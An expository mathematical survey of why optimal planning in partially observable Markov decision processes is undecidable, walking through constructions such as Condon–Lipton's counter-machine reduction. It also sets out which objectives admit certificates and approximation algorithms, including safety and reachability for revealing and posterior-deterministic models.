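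A blind agent's plan is a fixed sequence of actions. Choosing the actions at random would not help, because the success probability of a random plan is an average over the plans it might turn out to be. The plan is therefore a word whose letters are actions, and the world is a probabilistic finite automaton, a device that reads a word letter by letter and moves to a random new state after each one. Let $M_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for letter $a$, let $\pi$ be the starting distribution as a row vector, and let $f$ be a column vector with 1 for each accepting state and 0 for the others. The automaton accepts the word $a_1 a_2 \dots a_m$ with probability

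$$\pi\, M_{a_1} M_{a_2} \cdots M_{a_m} f$$

The emptiness problem is to decide whether any word has an acceptance probability above a given threshold $\lambda$. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) presents three proofs that no algorithm can do this, whatever the threshold between zero and one. Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda published the first in 1969, although most later papers credit Azaria Paz, whose 1971 monograph reproduces it. Volker Claus found the second in 1981. Anne Condon and Richard Lipton sketched the third in 1989, and it matters most for planning because it also rules out approximation. Their automaton never leaves its accepting state, so acceptance means reaching a target.

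### The Condon–Lipton proof

A two-counter machine has a finite program and two counters that hold whole numbers. At each step it checks which counters are zero, changes each counter by at most one and moves to a new program state. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that these machines can compute anything a Turing machine can, so no algorithm can decide whether a given machine, started with both counters at zero, ever halts.

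Condon and Lipton turn each counter machine into a world in which a blind agent does well only by writing out a halting run of that machine. For each configuration in the run, the agent writes the left counter's value as a block of zeros, the right counter's value as a block of ones, and then the program state. Suppose a machine starts in state s, adds one to the left counter and moves to t, then adds one to the right counter and halts in h. Its run is the word s0t01h#, where # marks the end.

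An automaton with finite memory can check most of such a word. It can confirm that the run starts with empty counters, follows the program from state to state and ends in a halting state. But it needs hidden coin flips to check that a counter went from 5,000 to 5,001, because the blocks can be longer than it can count.

Suppose the automaton has to compare two blocks of lengths $i$ and $j$. It tracks $i - j$ modulo 12, and if the remainder is not zero, it reports "different". If the remainder is zero, it relies on four fair coins. It flips the red coin twice for each symbol in the first block and the orange coin twice for each symbol in the second. It flips the blue and green coins once for each symbol in either block. The table shows the number of flips when the blocks have equal lengths and when they differ by twelve.

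| Coin | Blocks of 10 and 10 | Blocks of 10 and 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 20 | 20 |
| Orange | 20 | 44 |
| Blue | 20 | 32 |
| Green | 20 | 32 |

The automaton reports "different" if the red or the orange coin came up heads every time and neither blue nor green did. It reports "same" if the blue or the green coin came up heads every time and neither red nor orange did. Otherwise it reports nothing, by far the most common outcome. With equal blocks the two reports are equally likely, by symmetry. With blocks of 10 and 22, the red coin shows only heads with probability $2^{-20}$, while the probability that blue or green shows only heads is at most $2 \cdot 2^{-32} = 2^{-31}$. "Different" is then at least $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ times as likely as "same", and the same bound holds for any two unequal blocks.

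The automaton makes one such comparison for every pair of consecutive values of each counter, adjusting where the program adds or subtracts one. It runs at most four comparisons at a time, so finite memory is enough. If every comparison gives "same", the automaton records the run as valid, and if every one gives "different", it records the run as invalid. For a true run, the two results are equally likely. A false run contains at least one wrong block, which makes "invalid" at least 2,048 times as likely as "valid", and none of the other comparisons can make "valid" the likelier result.

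Nearly every reading of a run gives no result, so the agent writes the same run again and again. The automaton accepts at the first "valid" and rejects at the tenth "invalid". It also rejects if the word breaks the format or ends too early. If the machine halts, the agent can repeat its true halting run, and ten "invalid" results come before the first "valid" one with probability $2^{-10}$, which is less than 0.001. With enough repetitions the agent succeeds with probability above 0.99. If the machine never halts, every run that the agent can write is false, and ten "invalid" results come first with probability at least

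$$\left(\frac{2^{11}}{2^{11}+1}\right)^{10} \approx 0.995$$

No plan then succeeds with probability above 0.01. An algorithm that could decide whether some plan succeeds with probability above one half would therefore decide whether the machine halts, which is impossible.

Replacing 10 and 12 with larger numbers brings the probabilities in the two cases as close to one and zero as desired. Rote also shows that the result holds even with two actions and fair coins. The plans, however, are extremely long. Rote estimates that a halting run of $m$ steps needs about $5 \cdot 4^{m^2}$ repetitions, or about $8 \times 10^{60}$ for ten steps.

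### A fixed world with seven states

The difficulty arises even in small models. In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, Rote (2024) constructs a single seven-state automaton for which the emptiness problem is undecidable when only the starting distribution varies. The abstract gives the automaton five input symbols, but the theorem and its proof give six. Five symbols are enough for a six-state variant in which the states have fractional output values and only those values vary.

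This proof uses the Post correspondence problem, which gives a list of pairs of words and asks for a sequence of pairs whose first words, joined together, spell the same thing as their second words. With the pairs (a, ab) and (bc, c), taking one after the other spells abc both times. No algorithm can solve the problem in general. In Rote's construction, each action stands for one pair, and the matrices keep track of the two joined words $v$ and $w$ as decimal fractions $0.v$ and $0.w$. Before some rescaling, the product of the matrices gives

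$$-(0.v - 0.w)^2 + \frac{10^{-2|v|}}{99}$$

where $|v|$ is the number of digits in $v$. The words use only the digit pairs 11 and 12, and this makes the expression positive exactly when $v = w$. Earlier work had shown that the Post problem stays undecidable for a certain list of seven pairs in which six are fixed. The seventh always comes first in a solution, so Rote builds it into the starting distribution. The other six pairs become the six fixed actions.

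In POMDP terms, a blind agent is in a completely known world with seven states and six actions. No program can take the agent's initial belief and always decide correctly whether some plan ends in the accepting state with probability above 1/7. But the rescaling multiplies the expression by 0.01 for every action, so in all the undecidable instances the best achievable probability is 1/7 to at least five decimal places. An exact threshold can therefore be undecidable even when the probability is easy to approximate. Ruling out approximation as well requires the wide gap in Condon and Lipton's construction.

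### From automata to planning

*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) applied these results to planning. It showed that no algorithm can decide whether a probabilistic planning problem has a plan whose success probability exceeds a threshold. It also proved undecidability for POMDPs with discounted, total or average rewards, and for policies that must avoid certain states.

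For reachability, Fijalkow and colleagues note that no algorithm can even tell a value above 2/3 from one below 1/3. The Condon–Lipton construction gives a stronger result, that no algorithm that works for all POMDPs can guarantee an error smaller than one half. Suppose a program always returned a number within $\delta$ of the value, for some fixed $\delta$ below one half. For any positive $\varepsilon$ smaller than $1/2 - \delta$, there is a Condon–Lipton world whose value is above $1 - \varepsilon$ if the machine halts and at most $\varepsilon$ if it doesn't. The program would return more than one half in the first case and less than one half in the second, and so would decide halting. An error of at most one half can be guaranteed by always printing 0.5.

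The difficulty remains when the agent has sensors, because a general algorithm must also handle the blind agent. It does not arise for some classes of models, including one that contains the episodic Tiger problem.

With a deadline of $k$ steps the problem becomes decidable, because the agent has only finitely many histories to plan for. Deciding whether a policy can earn a given total reward by the deadline is PSPACE-complete, so an exhaustive search may take very long, but it always ends. For reachability without a deadline, no algorithm can always compute a deadline late enough that imposing it hardly changes the value. Combined with exhaustive search, such an algorithm would approximate the value, which no algorithm can do in general.

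Discounted rewards supply such a rule. If the agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and the discount factor is 0.95, the rewards after step $n$ add at most $20 \cdot 0.95^n$ to the total. After 149 steps that is less than 0.01, so planning 149 steps ahead gives the value to within 0.01. However, a goal reached late counts for little. In the Condon–Lipton world, where the agent may need more than $10^{60}$ actions, the discounted value is practically zero even when the agent can reach its goal with probability 0.99.

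According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the results "apply to corresponding approximation problems as well". If approximation means getting within a fixed distance of the value, that can't be true of every model the abstract lists. The exceptions include discounted values and the probability of avoiding bad states forever.

### Why reachability has certificates only from below

Even when no algorithm can compute the value of a reachability problem, it may still be possible to confirm a lower bound on it. Let $\mathrm{val}_k$ be the best probability of reaching the target within $k$ steps. As $k$ grows, $\mathrm{val}_k$ rises to the value because, as argued earlier, finite memory is enough to come arbitrarily close to it. If the value is above $\lambda$, then $\mathrm{val}_k$ is also above $\lambda$ for some $k$, and a policy for those $k$ steps is a certificate. A checker can verify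 it by adding up the probabilities of the histories that reach the target. A program that tries $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on will find such a policy whenever one exists. The inequality has to be strict because finite plans may approach the value without attaining it. In the Tiger problem, for example, the value is one, but no finite plan reaches the target with probability one.

Finite-state controllers can be much shorter certificates than finite plans. For a halting run of ten steps, the finite plan in the Condon–Lipton world contains about $8 \times 10^{60}$ copies of a word of at most 122 letters. A controller that repeats the word forever needs at most 122 memory states and succeeds with probability exactly $1 - 2^{-10}$, or about 0.999.

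Upper bounds, by contrast, cannot always be certified. Suppose every true claim that the value is at most $\lambda$ had a certificate. One program could then search for a policy that beats $\lambda$ while another searched for a certificate that no policy does. One of the two would always finish, so together they would decide the emptiness problem, which is undecidable.

For any program that prints only true upper bounds on reachability values, there is a POMDP whose value is at most 0.01 but for which the program never prints a bound of 0.99 or less. This follows from the wide gap in the Condon–Lipton worlds, where the value is above 0.99 if the machine halts and at most 0.01 otherwise. A printed bound of 0.99 or less therefore proves that the machine never halts. If the program printed such a bound for every machine that never halts, we could decide halting by running the program and the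 machine side by side. Any fixed set of true mathematical axioms has the same limitation, because a program can list everything that follows from them.

People can still prove upper bounds for some models, but such a proof may require arbitrarily hard mathematics. For example, a counter machine can search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and halt if it finds one. The blind agent in the corresponding world has a value of at most 0.01 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and above 0.99 if it is false, so a proof that this agent's value is at most one half would also prove the conjecture.

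### Safety: bounds from both sides

Safety is easier to approximate than reachability, because the agent minimizes the probability of reaching a hazard instead of maximizing the probability of reaching a goal. For a fixed policy, the probability of avoiding the hazard forever is one minus the probability of reaching it. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that approximates the safety value of every POMDP to any precision.

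The best probability of staying safe for $n$ steps is a straightforward upper bound on the value. It never increases as $n$ grows, and it converges to the value because the agent has finitely many actions and observations. For a lower bound, one can plan for $n$ steps and count only the runs that end in a belief from which the agent can avoid the hazard with certainty. The belief-support methods for probability-one guarantees can identify these beliefs.

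A lower bound that counts only beliefs from which safety is certain can stay far below the true value. Consider a machine that is sound with probability 0.9 and otherwise has a hidden fault. A sound machine runs forever, while a faulty one breaks down with probability 0.1 at each step. The operator can only watch. The safety value is 0.9, and the probability of surviving $n$ steps is $0.9 + 0.1 \cdot 0.9^n$. This gives upper bounds of 0.935 after ten steps and 0.901 after 44, which come close to the safety value. But a fault remains possible as long as the machine runs, so the operator never reaches a belief from which safety is certain, and the lower bound stays at zero.

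Bertrand and colleagues call a model decisive if, with probability one, a run reaches either the target or a state from which the target can no longer be reached. They adapt this definition to models with choices, show that the belief model of a POMDP can lack the property they need, and use a modified model when it does. A better lower bound works because the agent can bet on part of its support. If some of the states it considers possible form a winning support for safety, it can act as though the true state were among them, and it stays safe at least whenever that is so. In the example, betting that the machine is sound immediately gives a lower bound of 0.9.

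The bet is good enough in general because there are finitely many supports. In a POMDP with $N$ states, an agent that can certainly stay safe for $2^N$ steps from some support can do so forever. Under an optimal policy that makes no random choices, the agent's probability of remaining safe tends to one along almost every run on which the hazard never occurs. When this probability has reached $1 - \delta$, some states in the current support may still lead to the hazard within $2^N$ steps. From each of these the hazard occurs with at least some fixed probability $p > 0$, so their combined probability in the belief is at most $\delta/p$. From the rest of the support, the agent is certain to stay safe for $2^N$ steps, so that part is winning, and a bet on it succeeds with probability at least $1 - \delta/p$. As $\delta$ shrinks, the lower bound approaches the value.

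This argument fails for reachability because an agent trying to reach a target can postpone the outcome. In the Condon–Lipton world, it can write one endless block of zeros, so that the automaton never completes a test. An upper bound that counts unfinished runs as possible successes then never falls below one. Postponement also helps an agent trying to avoid a hazard, but a run that delays the hazard forever is a success for safety.

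Chatterjee, Henzinger and Tracol (2011) show in *The Decidability Frontier for Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words* that exact thresholds remain undecidable even for safety. They again start from the Post correspondence problem. They build one automaton for the first words of the pairs and another for the second words, so that the probability of staying safe encodes the joined word as a fraction. If a hidden coin flip selects either the first automaton or a reversed version of the second, a plan is safe with probability exactly one half when the two joined words agree. They then use this equality question to prove that thresholds are undecidable.

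This is consistent with being able to approximate the safety value. If the value differs from $\lambda$, the two bounds eventually both lie on the same side of $\lambda$ and show whether the value is above or below it. If the value equals $\lambda$, the bounds converge to $\lambda$ from both sides without ever establishing that it does, and no algorithm can always recognise this case. This limitation is usually acceptable in engineering, because the difference between a safety value of exactly 0.99 and one of 0.990001 rarely matters. It is decidable whether the safety value is 1, since limit-sure and almost-sure safety coincide.

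### The value-one problem

For reachability, no algorithm can decide whether the value is one. This question is called the limit-sure question, or the value-one problem for blind agents. The Condon–Lipton construction doesn't prove this undecidability, because even with a true run, ten "invalid" results come first with probability $2^{-10}$, so the value is below one whether or not the machine halts.

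Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj gave a suitable construction in 2010. No algorithm can decide, for every probabilistic automaton, whether some word has an acceptance probability above one half. They build a world from such an automaton $A$, and the world proceeds in rounds. In each round the agent submits $n$ words to $A$, and a hidden fair coin selects one of two rules. Under the first rule, the agent reaches the goal if $A$ accepts all $n$ words. Under the second, it fails permanently if $A$ rejects all $n$. Otherwise a new round begins.

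If $A$ accepts no word with probability above one half, the agent is never more likely to reach the goal in a round than to fail, so the value is at most one half. If $A$ accepts some word with probability 0.6 and the agent submits it 20 times per round, a round that ends in either goal or failure is $(0.6/0.4)^{20}$, or about 3,300, times more likely to end in the goal. Such rounds are rare, but the probability of at least one in about 250,000 rounds is 0.99. With more submissions per round and more rounds, the success probability comes as close to one as desired. The value is therefore either one or at most one half. Rote calculates that a gap problem of this kind is already undecidable with fifteen states and six actions.

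Positive Büchi success is undecidable because it is equivalent to this problem, and one direction of the equivalence is short. Suppose a blind agent has value one for reaching a goal. Add an action that returns it to the start through a marked state if it is at the goal, and otherwise sends it to a dead end. The agent can play a plan that succeeds with probability at least $1 - 1/2$, return, play one that succeeds with probability at least $1 - 1/4$, and so on. It passes through the marked state infinitely often with probability at least

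$$\prod_{j=1}^{\infty} \left(1 - 2^{-j}\right) \approx 0.289$$

If the value is some $v < 1$ instead, the agent survives $n$ returns with probability at most $v^n$, which tends to zero. So the agent has a positive chance of Büchi success exactly when its original value is one. Fijalkow also cites a reduction in the other direction, which makes the automaton exponentially larger.

These problems are harder than halting, as measured by the arithmetical hierarchy. A problem is in $\Sigma_1$ if a yes answer always has a certificate. It is in $\Sigma_2$ if a yes answer means that for some $x$, a checkable condition holds for every $y$, and in $\Pi_2$ if it means that for every $x$, the condition holds for some $y$. The complement of a $\Sigma_2$ problem is a $\Pi_2$ problem. A value of one means that for every $n$, some plan succeeds with probability above $1 - 1/n$, so deciding whether the value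 is one is a $\Pi_2$ problem.

Papers classify these problems inconsistently. Fijalkow calls both the value-one problem and the Büchi problem $\Sigma_2$-complete without separating each question from its complement, as the original papers do. *Power of Randomization in Automata on Infinite Strings* (Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan, 2011) proves that deciding whether no word has a positive probability of Büchi success is $\Sigma_2$-complete. *Probabilistic Automata with Isolated Cut-Points* (Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan, 2013) proves the same for deciding whether a threshold is isolated, meaning that the acceptance probabilities of all words keep a fixed distance from it. The threshold one is isolated exactly when the value is below one. "The value is below one" and "no plan has a positive chance of Büchi success" are therefore $\Sigma_2$-complete, while their complements, "the value is one"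 and "some plan has a positive chance of Büchi success", are $\Pi_2$-complete. *Emptiness Under Isolation and the Value Problem for Hierarchical Probabilistic Automata* (Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan) correctly gives $\Pi_2$ for deciding whether the value equals a given number, but also gives it for isolation and Büchi emptiness, which contradicts the two earlier papers.

Chadha and colleagues prove hardness by encoding the question of whether a counter machine halts on infinitely many inputs. The agent has to keep writing out longer and longer halting runs, so a single halting run is no longer enough. As a result, neither answer to the value-one question has a certificate in general. Even a program given the correct answer to every halting question could not decide the value-one question, although it could decide whether a reachability value is above 0.9.

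The two possible values in the Condon–Lipton worlds lie far apart, but individual plans can still succeed with probability near one half, for example by repeating a true run too few times. Deciding emptiness looks easier if no plan's success probability is close to the threshold. In their 2017 paper on hierarchical automata, Chadha and colleagues describe it as unknown whether emptiness is decidable in that case.

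### What has a certificate

The results for coBüchi and Büchi objectives follow from the cases above. A coBüchi run is one that is safe from some step $n$ onwards, so the coBüchi value is the supremum, over all $n$, of the best probability of being safe from step $n$ on. Each of these probabilities has certified lower bounds that come arbitrarily close to it, so every true strict lower bound on the coBüchi value has a certificate. For Büchi objectives, the $\Pi_2$ result shows that the value may be above zero without any certificate that it is. A finite-state controller still certifies its own success probability, but even the best finite-state controllers may fall short of the value. Neither objective has certificates for all true upper bounds, because reaching a target that the agent can never leave is a special case of both.

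In the table, "always" means that every true claim of that kind has a certificate that an algorithm can find and check. The inequalities are strict. For discounted rewards, $\lambda$ is a reward instead of a probability.

| Objective | From below: "the value is above $\lambda$" | From above: "the value is below $\lambda$" |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability within $k$ steps | always, by a $k$-step policy | always, by exhaustive search |
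| Discounted reward | always, by a policy for finitely many steps | always, by exhaustive search plus a bound on later rewards |
| Safety | always, by a finite plan followed by a bet on a winning support | always, by the best probability of staying safe for $n$ steps |
| Reachability | always, by a policy for finitely many steps or a finite-state controller | not in general |
| coBüchi | always, by a finite plan followed by a safety certificate | not in general |
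| Büchi and parity | not in general, though a finite-state controller certifies what it achieves itself | not in general |

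## Theorems for agents whose sensors reveal enough

In models where the best achievable probability of reaching a target is impossible to approximate, hidden random events keep changing the state, and the agent never learns for certain how those events turned out. If a model lacks either feature, an algorithm can approximate that probability. In a revealing POMDP, the agent has some chance of learning the exact state after every step. In a posterior-deterministic POMDP, once the agent knows the state, it knows every later state too.

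### Revealing POMDPs

Suppose that action $a$ can take the world from state $q$ to state $q'$. A POMDP is revealing if every such transition can produce an observation $o$ that identifies $q'$:

$$T(o, q' \mid q, a) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad T(o, r' \mid r, a) = 0 \text{ for all } r \text{ and all } r' \neq q'$$

This observation can be very unlikely, but it must never be wrong. The Tiger problem with the two error-free signals is revealing, as long as the agent also sees what is behind the door it opens. The original Tiger problem is not revealing, because the agent can hear each sound with the tiger behind either door.

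Belly and colleagues call a POMDP "strongly revealing" if every transition can reveal the new state. They proved that deciding whether an agent can achieve a parity objective almost surely is EXPTIME-complete for these models, although for POMDPs in general the problem is undecidable even for coBüchi objectives. Their algorithm solves the belief-support model as an ordinary MDP, giving each support the highest priority among its states. This method can fail for other POMDPs, but it works here because, under a suitable policy, an agent that keeps returning to a support also keeps visiting every state in it. The result does not extend to models with an opponent, where the problem is undecidable for coBüchi objectives even if the model is strongly revealing.

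Belly and colleagues call a POMDP weakly revealing if, under every policy, the agent learns its state infinitely often with probability one, as in a system that keeps visibly resetting. Even then, deciding whether the agent can succeed almost surely is EXPTIME-complete for objectives with priorities 0, 1 and 2 but undecidable for priorities 1, 2 and 3. In these objectives, the largest priority that occurs infinitely often determines whether the agent succeeds. The paper's example resembles the repeated Tiger problem, in which an agent needs infinite memory to guess wrong only finitely often. The agent returns to a known starting state after every guess, but it never learns the hidden state before guessing.

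Visible resets do not make reachability values approximable either, even though the agent learns its state at every reset. Suppose one of the Condon–Lipton worlds has a visible reset that returns it to the start with probability one half at every step, and an added action that ends the run, successfully if the hidden state is accepting. The agent can restart its plan after each reset until it completes the plan without interruption, so the value is the same as in the original world, and no algorithm can approximate it. This construction is impossible in a revealing POMDP because the agent also has a chance of learning the result of each hidden coin flip.

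### Why a bounded horizon is enough

*Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) shows that an algorithm can approximate the value of a revealing POMDP in exponential time, for reachability and all parity objectives. It also shows that every such POMDP has a policy that attains its value. If the value is one, that policy succeeds with probability one, so limit-sure and almost-sure success coincide.

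The proof for reachability uses reliable actions, which are actions that do not lower the best achievable success probability at the current belief. Every belief has at least one reliable action, but a policy that takes only reliable actions may never reach the goal. In the original Tiger problem, the best achievable success probability is one however long the agent has listened, while opening a door succeeds with a probability below one. Listening is therefore the only reliable action, and an agent that takes only reliable actions listens forever.

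This cannot happen in a revealing POMDP if the agent chooses at random among its reliable actions. From any belief, there is a chance that the next observation identifies the state. From a known state, some path of reliable actions leads to the target or to a state from which the target is out of reach, and there is a chance that the agent follows this path and learns its state at every step. Let $\delta$ be the smallest positive probability in the model. Within $|Q| + 2$ steps, the agent knows that it has reached one of these final states with probability at least

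$$p = \delta^2 \left(\frac{\delta}{|A|}\right)^{|Q|}$$

If the outcome is still open after $|Q| + 2$ steps, the same argument applies to the next $|Q| + 2$, so the probability that it is still open after $m$ such blocks is at most $(1-p)^m$. A long enough finite horizon therefore gives the value to any desired precision. To find the best result within that horizon, the algorithm rounds beliefs to a fine grid and works backwards from the last step.

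The bounds are far too large for practical use. With three states, two actions and a smallest probability of 0.1, $p$ is 0.00000125. The horizon for an error of 0.01 is about 18 million steps, and the grid for a further error of 0.01 has more than $10^{19}$ points. Many models settle much sooner than the theorem guarantees.

Parity objectives reduce to reachability. With probability one, a run eventually settles in a set of states and actions that it repeats forever. If some policy has a positive chance of settling in a set that satisfies the objective, an agent that knows it is in one of that set's states can satisfy the objective with probability one. The agent acts safely until an observation identifies its state, then heads for the next state and action on a list of all those in the set. If it loses track of its state on the way, it tries again. The parity value is therefore the highest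 probability of reaching a known state from which the agent can satisfy the objective with probability one.

### Long-run averages

For some systems with no final goal, an operator cares about the average reward per step over an unlimited time, such as the fraction of time a service is available. No algorithm can approximate the best long-run average for every POMDP. Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* that approximating this average is EXPTIME-complete for revealing POMDPs. With rewards between 0 and 1, the problem remains EXPTIME-hard for any fixed error below one half.

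The belief-support model can be divided into regions in which the agent can stay forever and can get from any support to any other. Within a region, the starting belief does not affect the best long-run average reward. To see this, imagine two copies of the agent with different beliefs. One follows a good policy until an observation identifies its state. The other waits until it knows its state, travels to the state the first copy was in, and follows the same policy from there. The second copy loses only a finite number of steps, and their effect on the average shrinks to zero.

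The problem then becomes a reachability problem. Whenever the agent knows its state, it may "commit", which ends the run and succeeds with probability equal to the best average it could earn by staying in a region that contains that state. The best success probability in this new problem equals the best long-run average in the old one. An engineer could use the result to compare sensors. More reliable sensors are worth buying if they raise the achievable average by more than their extra cost, measured on the same scale.

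### Posterior-deterministic POMDPs

A POMDP is posterior-deterministic if, for every state $q$, action $a$ and observation $o$, there is at most one state $q'$ with $T(o, q' \mid q, a) > 0$. Transitions may still be random, but the previous state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Each candidate state then has at most one successor, so the belief support never grows, and all the agent's uncertainty about the state comes from its initial belief.

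Fijalkow and colleagues introduced this class in 2026 and proved that an algorithm can approximate the reachability value of every model in it. The class includes several older ones:

- In deterministic POMDPs, the state and action fully determine both the next state and the observation. Only finitely many beliefs can arise, so an algorithm can compute the value exactly from a finite MDP, which may be exponentially large.
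- In quasi-deterministic POMDPs, the next state is still determined but observations can be random. Infinitely many beliefs can arise.
- In multi-environment MDPs with a prior, the agent starts with a probability for each environment it might be in. The environment is the only hidden part of the state, and it never changes.

The episodic Tiger problem is quasi-deterministic, because listening does not move the tiger and opening a door ends the game. Its value is one, but no policy attains it, so limit-sure and almost-sure success can differ in this class. An algorithm that approximates the value also cannot distinguish a value of exactly one from one slightly below it. The repeated version is not posterior-deterministic, because an agent that knows where the tiger is no longer knows once the next round begins.

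A constant sensor delay is also manageable, although its natural model is usually not posterior-deterministic. If a sensor always reports the exact state three steps late, the last reported state and the actions since then contain everything the agent knows about its current state. There are finitely many such combinations, so the problem becomes an ordinary MDP.

### Unfolding beliefs into a tree

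The algorithm of Fijalkow and colleagues builds a tree with the initial belief at its root. Each belief branches into the available actions, and each action branches into the possible observations, which lead to new beliefs. When the algorithm stops at some depth, counting only the branches that have reached the target gives a lower bound on the value, and counting the unresolved branches as successes too gives an upper bound.

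In a simple tree of this kind, the bounds may never meet. If listening in the Tiger problem carries no information, the value is one half. But the agent can always listen once more, so there is always an unresolved branch that keeps the upper bound at one. The algorithm therefore looks for regions of belief supports like those in the long-run average proof, and applies three extra rules:

- Split: if observations within the region can tell some of the candidate states apart, replace the belief by one branch for each group of states that they cannot tell apart.
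- Exit: if they cannot tell any of the candidates apart, list the beliefs that can arise inside the region and branch into every way of leaving it.
- Cut: if the probability of a state falls below $\varepsilon / (2|Q|)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, drop that state.

The split rule gives the agent credit for knowledge it does not yet have. If $C$ ranges over the groups, $b(C)$ is the probability of a group and $b_C$ is the belief given that group, then

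$$\mathrm{val}(b) = \sum_{C} b(C)\, \mathrm{val}(b_C)$$

The agent can come arbitrarily close to this value by staying in the region for long enough. Suppose it chooses at random among the actions that keep it there, and that there are two candidates for the starting state. Each observation multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of its probabilities under the two candidates. The agent's probability for each candidate converges with probability one, because on average the next observation leaves it unchanged. If both limits were positive, these ratios would tend to one. A finite model has only finitely many ratios, so from some step on they would all equal one. But if some observation distinguishes the candidates, random play produces distinguishing observations infinitely often. The probability of one candidate must therefore tend to zero.

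This reasoning depends on posterior determinism. Inside a region, each candidate starting state corresponds to exactly one current state, so evidence about the starting state is also evidence about the current state. In a general POMDP, hidden random changes can make old evidence useless.

If no observation in the region distinguishes the candidates, Bayes' rule leaves the probabilities unchanged, and each step only moves them to new states, so at most $|Q|!$ beliefs can arise. For example, the blind agent on one of eight circular tracks always assigns probability 1/8 to each of eight places, and there are 9,699,690 such beliefs. The exit rule compares all of them and finds the one from which leaving is certain to succeed.

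For the ordinary Tiger problem, one split gives $0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 1 = 1$. If listening carries no information, the exit rule gives 0.5. The cut rule handles cases such as the scanner that fires with probability 0.1 in cell A and never in cell B, where each silent scan makes A less likely but never rules it out. That model has four states, so the cut-off for an error of 0.02 is 0.0025. If both cells are equally likely at the start, the probability of A falls below the cut-off after 57 silent scans. The algorithm then drops A, and about 130 levels of the tree are enough for the required precision.

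The depth that the proof guarantees for this four-state model is about $10^{119}$. In general, the algorithm runs in triply exponential time, and Fijalkow and colleagues do not know whether the problem requires that much time. It is also open whether the approach extends from reachability to parity objectives.

### A GPS fix, a camera and a payload

Suppose a robot moves on a grid, and its wheels sometimes slip, leaving it in the same cell. Its GPS receiver sometimes reports the exact cell and otherwise reports nothing. If the cell is the only hidden part of the state, the model is revealing. But it is not posterior-deterministic, because a robot that knows its cell and then moves without getting a new GPS reading may be in either of two cells.

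But the observation has to identify the whole state, not only the position. Asadi and colleagues (2026) discuss this for systems with several sensors, each of which reports either the exact value of one variable or nothing. Such a model is revealing if, after every possible transition, there is some chance that all the sensors report at once. This condition can hold even if the sensors fail independently. If the GPS reports a fifth of the time and a door sensor a tenth of the time, both report in 2 per cent of steps. But if the GPS works only outdoors and the door sensor only indoors, they never report together, and the robot may learn each variable again and again without ever knowing the complete state.

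A camera that can mislabel anything it sees does not make a model revealing, however rarely it errs. Discarding low-confidence labels helps only if the remaining labels are never wrong. The model is still posterior-deterministic if the camera has to identify a fixed object, as in the Tiger problem. If the camera is the robot's only means of locating itself and the wheels can slip, the model is neither revealing nor posterior-deterministic.

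Suppose the robot always sees its position but carries a payload of unknown weight, and heavier payloads make it slip more often. With a prior over the possible weights, this is a multi-environment MDP and therefore posterior-deterministic. The robot can gradually tell the weights apart by counting slips. The value is an average over the prior, so it does not guarantee the same success probability for each weight. The weight may also change, for example by losing a fixed amount of fuel with each move, provided that the previous state, the action and the observation determine the new weight. If the weight changes at random without the robot noticing, the model is no longer posterior-deterministic.

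| Robot | Revealing | Posterior-deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels slip, exact GPS fix sometimes | yes | no |
| Position always visible, fixed unknown payload | no | yes |
| Fallible camera, fixed unknown object, position always visible | no | yes |
| Fallible camera for position, unknown start, moves never fail | no | yes |
| Fallible camera for position, wheels slip | no | no |
| Wheels slip, exact GPS fix sometimes, fixed unknown payload | no | no |

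Neither theorem applies to the last robot, even though each of its two kinds of uncertainty is manageable on its own. The robot never learns its payload for certain, and it can lose track of its position. Adding a scale that sometimes reports the exact weight at the same time as a GPS fix would make the model revealing.

### Proving that a system belongs to a class

If the model is written down, a program can check in polynomial time whether every transition has an identifying observation, or whether each combination of state, action and observation leaves at most one successor. Deciding whether a model is weakly revealing is much harder, and Belly and colleagues show that it is EXPTIME-complete.

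It is hard to show that the real system has the same impossible transitions as the model. For the GPS robot, an engineer must show that a complete fix can follow every transition and that a fix is never wrong. Trials can show that fixes occur, but not that false fixes have probability zero, because any finite number of trials can miss a rare event. For the payload robot, the engineer must show that the weight never changes at random without the robot noticing. Evidence that such events never happen has to come mainly from the design of the sensor or the physics of the load.

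A small violation of an assumption can invalidate a guarantee of success with probability one while barely changing the actual probability of success. Suppose a controller finishes within 1,000 steps and each step has at most a one-in-a-million chance of a false fix. These chances add up to at most 0.001, so false fixes lower the controller's probability of success by at most that amount.

The theorems can also help with a POMDP outside these classes. Belly and colleagues suggest adding a small chance that each step reveals the new state. The agent can ignore the extra observations, so any policy that worked before still works. If the modified model has no almost-sure policy, then, the original has none either, and an algorithm can check whether the modified model has one for any parity objective. They recommend solving the fully observed version first because it takes only polynomial time,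 but the revealing version can rule out an almost-sure policy in more cases. In one of their examples, the agent can be sure of succeeding only if it knows which of two states it is in right after its first move. With full observation it always knows, so it can succeed with probability one. In the revealing version it may have to guess, so neither that version nor the original has an almost-sure policy.

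## Checking or constraining one particular policy

An algorithm can compute the exact success probability of any finite-state controller, even in a model where no algorithm can approximate the best achievable probability. Finding a good controller is harder, so researchers generate controllers with heuristic methods and then check them. When an agent is too complicated to check, they can restrict its actions while it runs.

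### The Markov chain of controller and world

Each state of the Markov chain that a controller forms with the world is a pair of a world state $q$ and a memory state $m$. Let $x(q,m)$ be the probability of reaching the goal from the pair. It is 1 if $q$ is a goal state and 0 if no path leads from the pair to the goal. For every other pair,

$$x(q,m) = \sum_{q',\,m'} P(q', m' \mid q, m)\; x(q', m')$$

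Each pair has one linear equation, and the system has exactly one solution, which standard elimination finds in polynomial time. Without the rule about pairs with no path to the goal, the solution might not be unique. For a Tiger agent that listens forever, the equation alone reduces to $x = x$, which any number satisfies, although the agent's success probability is zero.

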